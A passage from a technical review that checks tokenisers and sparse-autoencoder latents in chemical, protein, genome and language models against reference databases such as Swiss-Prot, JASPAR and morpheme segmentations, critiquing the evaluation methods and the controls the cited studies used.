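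Better detection didn't reliably improve the predictions, though. When Karnysheva and colleagues gave MolFormer extra training on molecules containing furan, the probe for furan improved but the model's error on lipophilicity rose from 0.565 to 0.596. For a smaller ChemBERTa model, the same training reduced the error from 0.675 to 0.641. When Balaji and colleagues made models larger, probes for molecular properties kept improving up to a billion parameters, but the total score on 22 molecular design tasks rose only from 16.45 at 5 million parameters to 16.68 at a billion.

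## Protein and genome models compared with biological databases

Biologists have spent decades marking the functional parts of proteins and DNA in shared databases, starting long before protein language models existed. Researchers who study protein models can use these databases instead of compiling their own list of patterns, as Kenneth and colleagues had to for molecules. This history makes the databases a better reference than a home-made list, although they have large gaps.

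### What the databases contain

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long. Biologists write each of the 20 common types as a letter, so the sequence for insulin begins MALWMRLLPLLA. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which can bring together amino acids that are far apart in the sequence. A domain is a stretch of the chain, sometimes hundreds of amino acids long, with its own structure and function. A motif is a shorter recurring pattern, such as the few amino acids that hold a metal ion in place.

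Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database, records such structures amino acid by amino acid. An entry may give the start and end of a domain and the position inside it that binds a particular molecule. PROSITE describes domains and motifs and gives their location in each protein, and InterPro combines several databases of this kind. Curators transfer many labels from a well-studied protein to relatives with similar sequences, without experiments on the relatives themselves, so the labels partly reflect similarities that a model can also learn from the sequences.

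For DNA, a common reference is JASPAR, a library of the short sequences bound by transcription factors, which are proteins that help switch genes on and off. A factor can bind to slightly different sequences, so JASPAR uses a table called a position weight matrix to give the probability of each of the four DNA letters at each position. For the factor SOX18, the most probable letters at the first six positions are A, A, C, A, A and T, with probabilities between 0.60 and 1. At the last two positions, every letter has a probability below 0.5.

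A program can search a genome for sequences that fit these matrices, but a fit doesn't prove that the factor binds there. *DNAMotifTokenizer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predicted motifs cover about 60% of the human genome, so a learned unit could easily overlap with one by chance.

### Tokens and the edges of domains

Suyunu, Taylan and Özgür compared tokens with the protein domains listed in PROSITE in *Linguistic Laws Meet Protein Sequences* (2024). They trained BPE, WordPiece and Unigram-LM tokenisers on 15 million protein sequences, with vocabularies of 400 to 6,400 tokens, and applied them to about 12,000 other proteins. PROSITE lists 4,646 domains in 3,377 of these proteins. A domain counted as a hit only if its start and end both fell exactly on token boundaries.

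BPE had the most hits by a small margin, and the hit rate fell as the vocabularies grew. Suyunu and colleagues take the decline as evidence that the tokens are not real units of proteins. If they were, a larger vocabulary would join small units within the same domain, and the token boundaries at the domain's edges would remain, so the hit rate would stay level. Since it fell, many of the longer tokens must cross those edges.

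A simpler explanation for BPE's lead, which Suyunu and colleagues also give, is that it split the test proteins into shorter tokens. If tokens average L amino acids and the cuts ignore domains, the probability of a cut is about 1/L at any given position and about 1/L² at both edges of a domain. That second probability is 25% for tokens of two amino acids and 11% for tokens of three. Suyunu and colleagues don't compare their hit rates with a baseline like this, so we can't tell whether any tokeniser did better than random cuts.

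The test is also strict in some ways. A cut that misses the edge by one amino acid counts as a failure, just like one that misses by fifty. Tokenisers for English usually start with many correct boundaries because the software splits the text at spaces before any learning begins, but proteins have no spaces. Because a domain is much longer than a typical token, the result is also little evidence of whether tokens match short motifs.

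Still, there is good reason to expect BPE to do badly on proteins, because it can merge only strings that recur exactly, and evolution keeps replacing amino acids. Two versions of a domain can differ in most of their amino acids and still fold into the same shape, whereas a carboxylic acid group has the same atoms in every molecule. Exact repeats are even rarer in the training data because the sequences come from UniRef50, which reduces redundancy by grouping sequences that are at least 50% identical.

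The tokenisers disagreed more as their vocabularies grew, as they did on molecules. With 400 tokens, BPE and WordPiece shared 98% of their vocabulary, and Unigram-LM shared 83 to 84% with them. With 6,400 tokens, these figures fell to 72% and 47%. The high overlap at 400 tokens should be read with caution, though, because the 20 amino-acid letters form only 400 possible pairs, which leaves few alternative pieces for a small vocabulary.

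### Building known motifs into the tokeniser

Zhou and colleagues started from the database instead. They converted JASPAR's matrices into fixed strings by taking the most probable letter at each position and dropping uncertain positions at the ends, which turns the SOX18 matrix into AACAAT. Their vocabulary has 827 of these motif strings, all 64 three-letter sequences, the single letters and a few special markers. The tokeniser reads DNA from left to right and uses a motif wherever one fits, choosing at random if several do. Where none fits, it uses the three-letter sequences and single letters.

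They trained the same type of model with this tokeniser and with several BPE tokenisers, then compared the models on five collections of prediction tasks. The BPE tokeniser closest in size has 1,024 tokens, learned from the whole human genome. DART-Eval is scored by accuracy and the rest by the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Benchmark | Motif tokeniser | BPE, 1,024 tokens |
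|---|---|---|
| GUE | 0.682 | 0.673 |
| SCREEN | 0.885 | 0.878 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.602 | 0.599 |
| Genomic Benchmarks | 0.698 | 0.707 |
| DART-Eval | 0.844 | 0.860 |

The motif tokeniser in *DNAMotifTokenizer* beats BPE on only three of the five benchmarks, and by less than 0.01 each time, although the abstract describes it as consistently better. It does worse than BPE on the other two, including DART-Eval, which has a task of finding transcription-factor motifs, where motif tokens ought to help most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's artificial sequences may not contain motifs in their natural proportions.

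Even where the motif tokeniser beat BPE, the motifs may have contributed little. When the tokeniser always chose the longest motif that fitted, instead of a random one, its GUE score dropped to 0.669, below BPE's. Reducing BPE's vocabulary from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens improved its scores on all five benchmarks, so vocabulary size also matters. Training BPE only on the regions with predicted motifs brought no clear gain. As with Llama 3's chemistry tokens, a control vocabulary of arbitrary strings of the same lengths would help to show how much the motifs contribute.

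### How InterPLM matches latents to Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, developed the method that many later studies of protein latents follow. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, note that the work has since appeared in *Nature Methods*. Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the protein. The preprint describes these steps:

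1. Train an SAE on each of the model's six layers, turning 320 neurons into 10,240 latents.
2. Rescale every latent so that its highest value across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins is 1.
3. Turn Swiss-Prot's annotations into yes-or-no labels for each amino acid. This gave 433 concepts with enough examples to score.
4. Compare every latent with every concept at five thresholds (0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8) and keep the threshold with the best F1.
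5. Count a match if the F1 is above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half.

They calculated precision per amino acid but recall per domain, because a latent can identify a domain while being active on only a few of its amino acids. For example, one latent is active on two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It had no false positives on the 45 test proteins with this domain, but its recall per amino acid was 0.011, for an F1 of about 0.02. When one correct amino acid counts as finding the domain, recall and F1 both rise to 1. This avoids the problem in Kenneth and colleagues' scoring, which required a latent to be active on every atom of a functional group.

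In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The gap is smaller in proportion, at 25% of the latents and 14% of the neurons, because there are far more latents than neurons. The number of different concepts matched is more informative. The latents covered up to 143 of the 433 concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons.

The scoring also put the neurons at a disadvantage. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1. Most values of a typical neuron then lie in the middle, so nearly every amino acid counts as a detection at the two lowest thresholds. A neuron that marks a concept with an unusually low value can't match it at all, because only values above a threshold count as detections. Testing more thresholds, and counting values below them as well as above, would give a fairer count.

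The control with a scrambled model is much more convincing. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the result and repeated the whole procedure. No latent matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched a single type of amino acid. The matches in the real model therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned and can't come from the scoring rule or the letters alone. Protein text has nothing like the lower-case letters that let probes detect aromatic rings in untrained chemical networks. (The comparison is not exact, because probes can pick up weaker traces than single latents can.)

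Simon and Zou divided the proteins at random, so close relatives can end up in both halves of the test. The halves are therefore less independent than they look, and a match may hold only for familiar families. Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, show how much this can matter in a related task. Their model, a general language model that they trained to predict protein structures, also predicts what proteins do. It scored 0.683 on all test proteins but only 0.508 on those less than 50% identical to any training protein. The effect is probably smaller for InterPLM, whose procedure fits far less to the data, but a split by protein family would show whether it is.

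Simon and Zou also tested whether some latents affect the model's predictions. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and three latents are active on such repeats. When Simon and Zou increased one of these latents on a single glycine, the model gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Increasing latents that respond to glycine in general changed the prediction only at the position of the intervention. The comparison is well designed, but it tests a pattern far simpler than a kinase domain.

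### Coarse labels and fine latents

Labels for whole proteins are easier to collect than labels for each amino acid, but matches to them are less informative. Gujral and colleagues used whole-protein labels in a 2025 *PNAS* study, described in MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. They expanded a protein's representation from, for example, 480 neurons to 20,000 latents, then asked the AI model Claude to compare the latents with known properties of each protein, such as its family, function and location in the cell. The latents most often encoded family and certain functions, including several metabolic processes.

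The properties came from outside the protein model, but Claude wrote the descriptions after seeing which proteins activated each latent. A latent that tracks a protein family does not necessarily mark the part responsible for the protein's function. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) measured how easily whole-protein labels match by chance. For InterPro labels, the typical F1 after random shuffling was about 0.5, which is InterPLM's threshold for a match. A threshold that works for labels on single amino acids can therefore be meaningless for labels on whole proteins.

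Setlur and colleagues tested whether the local shape of a protein's backbone predicts where a latent is active. For each latent in the same small ESM-2 model, they trained a classifier on 44 measurements of the surrounding stretch, such as its curvature and its contacts, along with a rough summary of its amino acids. They then shuffled the latent's active positions within each protein 100 times to measure how well the classifier would score by chance, and corrected for testing 10,240 latents at once.

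By this test, shape was a significant predictor for 93% of the latents in layer 4, while InterPro labels for single amino acids were significant for 61%. But significant here means only better than chance, and shape explains only a little of the activity of most latents. Setlur and colleagues measured prediction with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.01 for a random one. In layer 4, 82% of the latents with a significant result scored below 0.3, and only 6% scored above 0.6.

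Setlur and colleagues also found that the latents are often more specific than the labels. Four latents in layer 4 match the same InterPro label, for a domain found in histidine kinases and the protein HSP90, but each is active on a different part of the domain. On proteins that activate more than one of them, the active positions usually don't overlap at all. All four score above 0.65 on the shape test. AlphaFold, another neural network, predicted most of the shapes, so the researchers acknowledge that the comparison may be partly circular. They repeated it on a small set of experimentally determined structures.

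### Comparison with a sequence search

Biologists could find many of these matches without a language model by searching for proteins with similar sequences. Hu and colleagues compared latents with BLASTp, the standard tool for such searches. The task was to assign each of 974 microbial enzymes to one of 161 classes after training on 3,894 others. The correct classes came from Swiss-Prot, which lists enzymes by the type of reaction they speed up.

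A linear classifier predicted each protein's class using only which 64 SAE latents were most active for it. Other researchers had trained the SAE on the 6-billion-parameter model ESMC. The classifier was correct for 78.9% of the test proteins, compared with 80.5% for BLASTp and 57.3% for a classifier based on three-letter pieces of the sequence. Adding the latents' strengths raised its accuracy to 85.6%.

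BLASTp found no similar protein for 123 of the test proteins, and these count as errors. When it found one, it was right about 92% of the time. The latents are therefore most useful for the 123 proteins without a match, where the classifier's top five guesses included the right class 62% of the time.

However, Hu and colleagues don't include a classifier trained directly on ESMC's activations, so the advantage may come from the model rather than the SAE. The labels for individual latents are also weaker evidence than the class predictions, because GPT-5 wrote them. Still, the label of the latent most informative about one large group of enzymes describes the correct catalytic site.

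### Latents with no label, and labels that are missing

Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of InterPLM's latents across layers. The others are not necessarily artefacts, because Swiss-Prot is incomplete. Simon and Zou found some of its gaps by looking at proteins that activated a latent but lacked the label it matched. One latent is active on a single amino acid of the Nudix box, a known motif. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. InterPro lists a Nudix motif for the exception, so Swiss-Prot was almost certainly missing the label. They found a similar case for the peptidase S1 domain. A third latent suggested the location of binding sites in a group of enzymes, but this still needs confirmation.

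Missing labels lower the measured precision of a good latent. Suppose 1,000 proteins contain a motif and curators have labelled 600 of them. A latent activates on 900 of the 1,000, at the same rate for labelled and unlabelled proteins, and on 100 proteins without the motif.

| | Complete labels | 600 of 1,000 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 900/1,000 = 0.90 | 540/1,000 = 0.54 |
| Recall | 900/1,000 = 0.90 | 540/600 = 0.90 |
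| F1 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

The latent is unchanged, but 360 of its correct detections now count as errors. Recall stays the same in this example because the missing labels are spread evenly. In practice, curators are more likely to have labelled typical, well-studied proteins, which a latent probably finds more easily. Measured recall can therefore be too high while measured precision is too low.

Biological databases have large gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that ELM, a database of short protein motifs, contained only about 350 motifs as of 2025. Hu and colleagues write that fewer than 300,000 microbial proteins have curated enzyme labels, out of an estimated trillion or more. About half of the genes in a newly sequenced phage, a virus that infects bacteria, have no known function. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a protein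 language model to search for new proteins in phages, but most of the apparently new proteins were ones that the usual annotation methods had missed.

Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, built a larger pipeline to search for such gaps. It compares latents with more than 20 sources of annotation, aligns the three-dimensional structures of the regions where a latent is active, and uses a language model to write a description. The alignment can show that a latent responds to a consistent shape even when no label exists. The pipeline found at least 491 missing labels in CATH, a database that classifies protein structures. In unlabelled proteins from environmental samples, 615 of the 10,240 latents (6%) consistently picked out similar structures.

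Missing labels also allow a researcher to explain away any false alarm as a discovery. The Nudix and peptidase cases show that some apparent false alarms are correct, but not how many. Experts could estimate the proportion by checking randomly chosen false alarms mixed with positions where the latent is inactive, without knowing which are which. The second database also has to be independent. InterPro includes data from UniProt, and many of its entries come from comparing sequences, so its agreement with a latent shows that a protein resembles a known family, but only a laboratory experiment can show that the protein behaves like a member of that family.

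### Genomes

There is less evidence for DNA models. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (Guan, He and Zhang, 2025) trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome, and compared the latents with JASPAR's binding sites on chromosome 14. Some latents matched a motif with high precision, but recall varied. Others matched one of the four DNA letters. These matches are unremarkable because HyenaDNA reads DNA one letter at a time, and InterPLM's scrambled model produced the same kind of latent.

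Guan and colleagues report no scrambled control. A motif of a few letters is also much closer to the raw sequence than a protein domain is. JASPAR's sites are themselves predicted from the sequence, so a latent that matches them responds to the same strings as JASPAR's weight matrix. This is not evidence that the model represents where transcription factors bind. Experiments that measure binding in living cells would be a better reference.

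The Evo 2 team reported a latent for prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA, in a much larger model trained on genomes from all domains of life. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, independently tested this latent on a new set of genomes. In some genomes it was active almost only in the prophage regions, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. Its average Matthews correlation was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. That is a good result for a single latent that nobody trained to find prophages, but a few clean examples would have made it look more reliable than it is.

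Genes that work together tend to be active together, so a latent in a model of single-cell gene activity can match a database's list of related genes without representing which gene controls which. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined 82,525 latents from the model Geneformer and found that 52.4% had a significant association with at least one entry across five databases. It also found little sign that the models had learned how genes regulate one another.

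### Experiments and interventions

Laboratory measurements avoid the gaps in the databases because they record what a protein does even if no curator has labelled it. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared such measurements with latents that match functional labels, such as a kinase domain or an ATP binding site. The protein lost more function in the experiment when a mutation silenced one of these latents at more positions. The latents were not trained on the experimental data.

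This supports the labels more strongly than a higher F1 would. But harmful mutations tend to fall at positions that evolution has kept constant, and many kinds of latent may respond to those positions. Running the same test with unlabelled latents of similar activity would show whether the match to a functional label matters.

Melting temperature, a measure of a protein's stability, offers a similar check. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for latents that correlate with it in nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Some latents were active on amino acids and bonds already known to stabilise these proteins, while others suggested new candidates. Changing those amino acids in the laboratory and remeasuring the melting temperature would test the candidates directly.

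Interventions on latents have also started to include better controls. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) trained a model to generate protein regions that activate 30 latents, chosen because they were unusually active in proteins from one part of the cell, such as the nucleolus. A separate model, ProtGPS, predicted where in the cell the generated proteins would go. As a control, the researchers repeated the training with 30 latents picked at random.

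| Target | Score before training | 30 random latents | 30 chosen latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Chromosome | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Nuclear speckle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Stress granule | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| P-body | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The chosen latents did far better than the random ones for four of the five targets, so the effect depends on which latents the training rewards. But the two conditions were not equally strong, because in those four cases the generated proteins reached at least 93% of the target for the chosen latents and only 55 to 59% for the random ones. For P-bodies, where the figures were closer (69% and 61%), the chosen latents did worse than the random ones and worse than no training. ProtGPS only predicts where the proteins go, so cell experiments would have to confirm its predictions.

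Setlur and colleagues tested whether ESM-2 uses the shapes that its latents match. The small version of the model can't predict a full structure, but it can predict which amino acids touch. Across 947 proteins, they set each of 200 latents to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing other latents that were active about as often. For a significant share of the 200, zeroing the latent shifted the predicted contacts more, on the measurement tied to that latent, than zeroing the controls did. In their most detailed example, the shift grew steadily with the strength of the intervention, but the text and the figure caption contradict each other on whether contacts became less or more likely.

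## Subword tokens compared with morphemes

Morphemes are the closest equivalent in human language to functional groups, since they recur in many words much as functional groups recur in many molecules. Linguists had divided words into morphemes long before tokenisers existed. Unlike a SMILES string, a word often has a correct division, and when it does, each cut a tokeniser makes can be marked right or wrong.

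### How linguists divide words

Researchers call the correct division of a word into morphemes its gold segmentation. For "gathered", it is gather+ed. Many languages build longer words, such as the Turkish "arabaları", which consists of araba ("car"), -lar (plural) and -ı, which marks the object of a verb. Turkish is an agglutinative language, meaning that it adds one ending after another and each usually has a single function. In a fusional language, one ending has several functions. The -s of "walks" marks present tense, third person and singular, and it cannot be divided into a separate part for each.

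Even "arabaları" has more than one correct division, depending on the sentence. It can also mean "their car", and grammars then usually treat -ları as a single ending.

Other words have no good place to cut. "Sang" marks the past tense of "sing" by changing the vowel, not by adding a piece to the word. Arabic changes vowels this way systematically. Arnett and colleagues give the example of the root k-t-b, which has to do with writing. It appears in kataba ("he wrote") and kātib ("writer") with different vowels between the consonants, so no division into consecutive pieces can isolate it.

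Neighbouring morphemes can also merge. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy, 2025) includes the Telugu word ārthikābhivṛddhiki, "for economic development", which combines ārthika ("economic"), abhivṛddhi ("development") and the ending -ki. The last vowel of ārthika and the first vowel of abhivṛddhi become one long ā, which belongs to both morphemes. The paper's gold segmentation cuts the word only before -ki. One of its Unigram-LM tokenisers also cuts between "economic" and "development", which seems reasonable, but the extra cut counts as an error and lowers the tokeniser's precision for this word to 1/2.

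Reference works also differ on how to divide compounds. Stephen and Libovický (2026), in *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features*, give the example of the German word Wolkenkratzer ("skyscraper"). The CELEX database divides it into Wolke+n+kratz+er, while the MorphyNet database doesn't divide it at all.

### The Morpho Challenge and Unigram-LM

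In the Morpho Challenge, a series of contests held between 2005 and 2010, programs had to find the morphemes in long lists of words from languages such as English, Finnish and Turkish, without any correct divisions to learn from. The organisers first scored programs on where they divided the words. In later contests they checked whether words that share a morpheme according to linguists also share a unit in the program's analysis, so a program could get credit for connecting "sang" with "sing".

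Morfessor, a standard program for finding morphemes, looks for the word parts that give the shortest total message, much as FGCompress does for molecules. Bostrom and Durrett (2020) point out in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* that Unigram-LM is similar to Morfessor but lacks its assumptions about how long the parts should be. This similarity gives some reason to expect Unigram-LM to find morphemes, although nobody designed it to.

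Bostrom and Durrett trained BPE and Unigram-LM tokenizers on Wikipedia, each with a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. For English, they compared where the tokenizers split words with the morpheme boundaries in CELEX, using words of at least two morphemes and giving common words more weight. For Japanese, they compared the token boundaries with the output of MeCab, a dictionary-based program.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
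|---|---|---|---|
| English, BPE | 38.6% | 12.9% | 19.3% |
| English, Unigram-LM | 62.2% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Japanese, BPE | 78.6% | 69.5% | 73.8% |
| Japanese, Unigram-LM | 82.2% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

Unigram-LM was closer to the reference than BPE in both languages, whereas Heidenreich found the opposite for double-bonded atoms in molecules. BPE splits "tricycles" into t+ric+y+cles, while Unigram-LM splits it into tri+cycle+s. Bostrom and Durrett explain that a very frequent ending such as -s tends to merge with whatever precedes it, because BPE always merges the most frequent pair.

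Neither tokeniser is close to a linguist's analysis of English, though. BPE misses 87% of the true boundaries and Unigram-LM misses 80%, largely because they keep common words whole. The Japanese scores are higher, but Japanese is written without spaces, so many of its boundaries separate words rather than parts of words.

### MorphScore and its revision

CELEX covers only a few languages, so Arnett and Bergen created MorphScore, which covered 22. Arnett and colleagues later expanded it to 70 using Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated sentences that gives the dictionary form of every word, such as "launch" for "launched". Their software takes the longest stretch that a word shares with its dictionary form as the stem and treats anything before or after it as a prefix or suffix, which gives launch+ed.

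Finding a word's stem by taking the longest stretch it shares with its base form goes wrong for irregular words. The Afrikaans verb "wees" ("to be") has the present tense "is", so the longest shared stretch is "s" and the software would divide "is" into i+s. Arnett and colleagues therefore kept only words in which the stem stays intact and the pieces add up to the whole word. They also dropped the 16 of 86 languages that had fewer than 100 usable words. Arabic, Hebrew and Amharic are missing because of their interleaved roots, and Chinese, Vietnamese and Thai because they have few endings. The benchmark's 70 languages are therefore the ones in which cutting words into pieces works best.

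The original MorphScore measured accuracy, the share of words in which the tokeniser made a cut at the boundary between stem and ending. A tokeniser could therefore get a perfect score by splitting every word into letters. This mattered in practice because the tokenisers of Meta's Llama models cut some non-Latin scripts into pieces smaller than a character. The revised version reports precision and recall, and every unnecessary cut lowers precision. Among five widely used tokenisers, Llama 2's had the highest recall, 0.56, but a precision of only 0.13. The tokeniser of XGLM, another multilingual model, had a recall of 0.52 and the highest precision, 0.23.

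Another weakness the revision kept from the original is that its gold segmentations have at most one prefix, one stem and one suffix, so "arabaları" becomes araba+ları and "teachers" becomes teacher+s. A tokeniser that splits "teachers" into teach+er+s, as a linguist would, gets a precision of 1/2.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, criticised the original MorphScore for testing only one boundary per word. They compared it with F1 over all the boundaries:

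| Division | Original MorphScore | F1 over all boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| gather+ed | 1 | 1.00 |
| g+a+t+h+e+r+e+d | 1 | 0.25 |
| araba+lar+ı | 1 | 1.00 |
| araba+ları | 1 | 0.67 |
| arabalar+ı | 0 | 0.67 |

For the last two rows, Poelman and colleagues print the recall, 0.5, where the usual formula gives 0.67. They argue that the boundaries between suffixes may matter more than the one after the stem. A suffix is often only two or three letters long, so a misplaced cut can leave too little of it to recognise. In almost all of the 13 languages they tested, tokenisers missed these boundaries more often than the one after the stem.

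They also scored the same Unigram-LM tokenisers against different references, and the results show how much depends on the choice:

| Language and reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, MorphyNet | 30% | 62% | 40% |
| English, MorphScore data | 66% | 21% | 32% |
| Turkish, Morpho Challenge | 74% | 34% | 47% |
| Turkish, MorphScore data | 23% | 48% | 31% |

The Turkish tokeniser's precision is much lower on the MorphScore data, presumably because correct cuts between suffixes count as errors there. In English the difference probably comes from the choice of words. MorphyNet lists at least 100,000 forms per language, most of which must be rare, and a tokeniser splits rare words into many pieces. The MorphScore words come from ordinary sentences, and the tokeniser keeps many of them whole. Bostrom and Durrett, who weighted words by frequency, got almost the same precision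 and recall for Unigram-LM as in the second row. A statement such as "this tokeniser finds 60% of English morpheme boundaries" therefore means little unless the reader knows which words were tested.

### Matching tokens with grammatical features

Stephen and Libovický propose a score that uses UniMorph instead of a gold segmentation. UniMorph is a database that lists the grammatical features of word forms, such as verb, present tense and plural, in 169 languages. If a token is a morpheme, it should appear repeatedly in words with the same feature.

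They measure this with IBM Model 1, an early statistical machine translation algorithm that uses pairs of translated sentences to work out which word translates which. Here, a word's tokens replace one sentence and its features replace the other.

Their example is the German verb "mieten", to rent. The following miniature lexicon is invented to show the arithmetic, and real UniMorph entries have more features:

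- mieten ("we rent"): verb, plural
- miete ("I rent"): verb, singular
- sagen ("we say"): verb, plural
- sage ("I say"): verb, singular

Suppose a tokeniser splits "mieten", "miete", "sagen" and "sage" into miet+en, miet+e, sag+en and sag+e. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities and improves them by expectation-maximisation, as Unigram-LM does in training. Each round divides the credit for a feature among the word's tokens in proportion to their current probabilities, then uses each token's totals as its new probabilities.

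In the first round, "miet" gets half the credit for "verb" in both mieten and miete, half the credit for "plural" in one and half the credit for "singular" in the other. Its probabilities become 0.50 for verb and 0.25 for each of the other two. The token "en" occurs only in plural verbs, so it gets 0.50 for verb and 0.50 for plural. In the next round, "en" therefore receives two-thirds of the credit for "plural" in mieten, and the gap keeps growing:

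| Probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verb, given "miet" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| plural, given "miet" | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| verb, given "en" | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| plural, given "en" | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The score of a tokeniser is

score = average over words w of [average over tokens s in w of agg P(f | s)]

where f runs over the word's features and "agg" combines the probabilities for one token, for example by taking the largest or the mean. With the largest, miet+en scores (0.98 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.94. If the tokeniser keeps all four words whole, nothing separates "verb" from "plural", each gets a probability of 0.50, and mieten scores 0.50.

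The score doesn't measure whether a cut is in the right place. If the tokeniser returned mie+ten, mie+te, sa+gen and sa+ge, mieten would also score 0.94, because the algorithm uses only which tokens occur with which features. In a full lexicon, misplaced pieces will often turn up in unrelated words, which lowers their scores, but the same is true of correct pieces. The German ending -en, for example, also marks infinitives and the plurals of many nouns, so its probability is spread over several features even when the cut is correct.

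Stephen and Libovický tested the score on ten languages by comparing it with precision and recall, measured against gold segmentations. With separate features and the mean as the aggregate, the score's correlation with recall averages 0.77 over the languages in their table (their text gives 0.86). Hungarian is the exception, at 0.15. The correlation with precision is negative in eight of the ten languages.

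These correlations suggest that the score rewards finer splitting, although they write that it tends to penalise excessive splitting. Finer splitting usually raises recall and lowers precision, so a score that rises with recall and falls with precision may partly measure how finely a tokeniser cuts. Smaller vocabularies, which produce more cuts, also tended to score higher. Arnett and colleagues removed this same problem from MorphScore. The new score's ranking of the algorithms matches Bostrom and Durrett's, with Unigram-LM averaging about twice as high as BPE. Comparing tokenisers that use the same number of tokens per word would show how much of that lead is due to better cuts.

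### Tokens and human readers

Psychologists have data on words that don't depend on anyone's grammatical analysis. In the British Lexicon Project, people decided as quickly as they could whether a string of letters was a real word, for 28,730 English words. Beinborn and Pinter compared these data with tokenisers in 2023. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, describe the measure, called chunkability:

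chunkability = 1 − (number of tokens / number of letters)

A word's chunkability is 1 − (number of tokens ÷ number of letters), so "books", split into book+s, scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A tokeniser counts as cognitively plausible if people recognise words with high chunkability faster and more accurately. *ByteSpan* (2025) describes the final plausibility score as an average over four conditions: accuracy and reaction time for real words, and the same two measures for invented words.

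By this measure Unigram-LM is less plausible than BPE, so two independent references give opposite rankings of the algorithms. But chunkability doesn't depend on where the cuts are, so the split boo+ks also gets 0.6. Tokenisers tend to keep frequent words whole, and people recognise frequent words quickly, so word frequency alone could produce much of the correlation.

Reading times allow a more direct comparison, because people take longer to read words to which a language model assigns low probability. *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes* (2023) compared how well models using morphemes and models using BPE tokens predicted reading times. Overall, the two kinds of model did equally well, but a closer analysis led the researchers to advise caution about using BPE for detailed studies of human reading.

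Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, tested whether language models could tell real words from invented ones. Models that read single characters did this easily, while models with subword tokens did much worse unless the words appeared in sentences. The researchers see this as evidence against subword tokens as a model of how people process words. The result has little bearing on morphemes, though, because the study compared subword tokens with characters.

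### Does alignment make a better model?

Some researchers consider a tokeniser better if its tokens closely match morphemes. Poelman and colleagues set out the reasoning. A model isn't given the letters inside a token. If "-ed" is always its own token, the model can learn its meaning once and apply it to every verb. But if the tokeniser puts the ending inside hundreds of different tokens, such as "rupted" and "thered", the model has to learn the past tense separately for each. Others reply that a large model trains on enough text to learn all of these tokens anyway, and that matching morphemes is a fact about linguistics with little effect on performance.

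Bostrom and Durrett's experiment supports the first view. They trained otherwise identical models with each tokeniser, and the Unigram-LM models did better on every task. In English the differences were small, such as 89.3 against 88.2 on a question-answering test, and they trained each model only once, so chance could explain some of them. In Japanese question answering the gap was 12 points, 54.4 against 42.1. However, BPE often joined Japanese particles to the neighbouring word, and a model that marks its answer by choosing tokens can't leave such a particle out. The gap may therefore reflect this task more than how well the model learned the words' meanings.

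Arnett and colleagues found, in contrast, that models tended to perform slightly worse when their tokens aligned better with morphemes. They compared alignment with published results for several sizes of five families of models on seven tasks, one of which covered all 70 languages. Alignment measured by recall explained 2.4% of the variation in performance, and alignment measured by precision explained 0.5%. The relationship was negative for both measures.

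This doesn't show that alignment does harm, because the languages that Llama's tokenisers break into tiny pieces, and which therefore have high recall, often have little training data. Arnett and colleagues adjusted for the amount of data, but had only estimates of it for some models. One of their test statistics is negative, which should be impossible for a comparison of this kind, so the calculation needs checking. More generally, Poelman and colleagues warn that the effect of grammar is hard to isolate in comparisons across languages, since the training text, the tokeniser and the test all change along with it.

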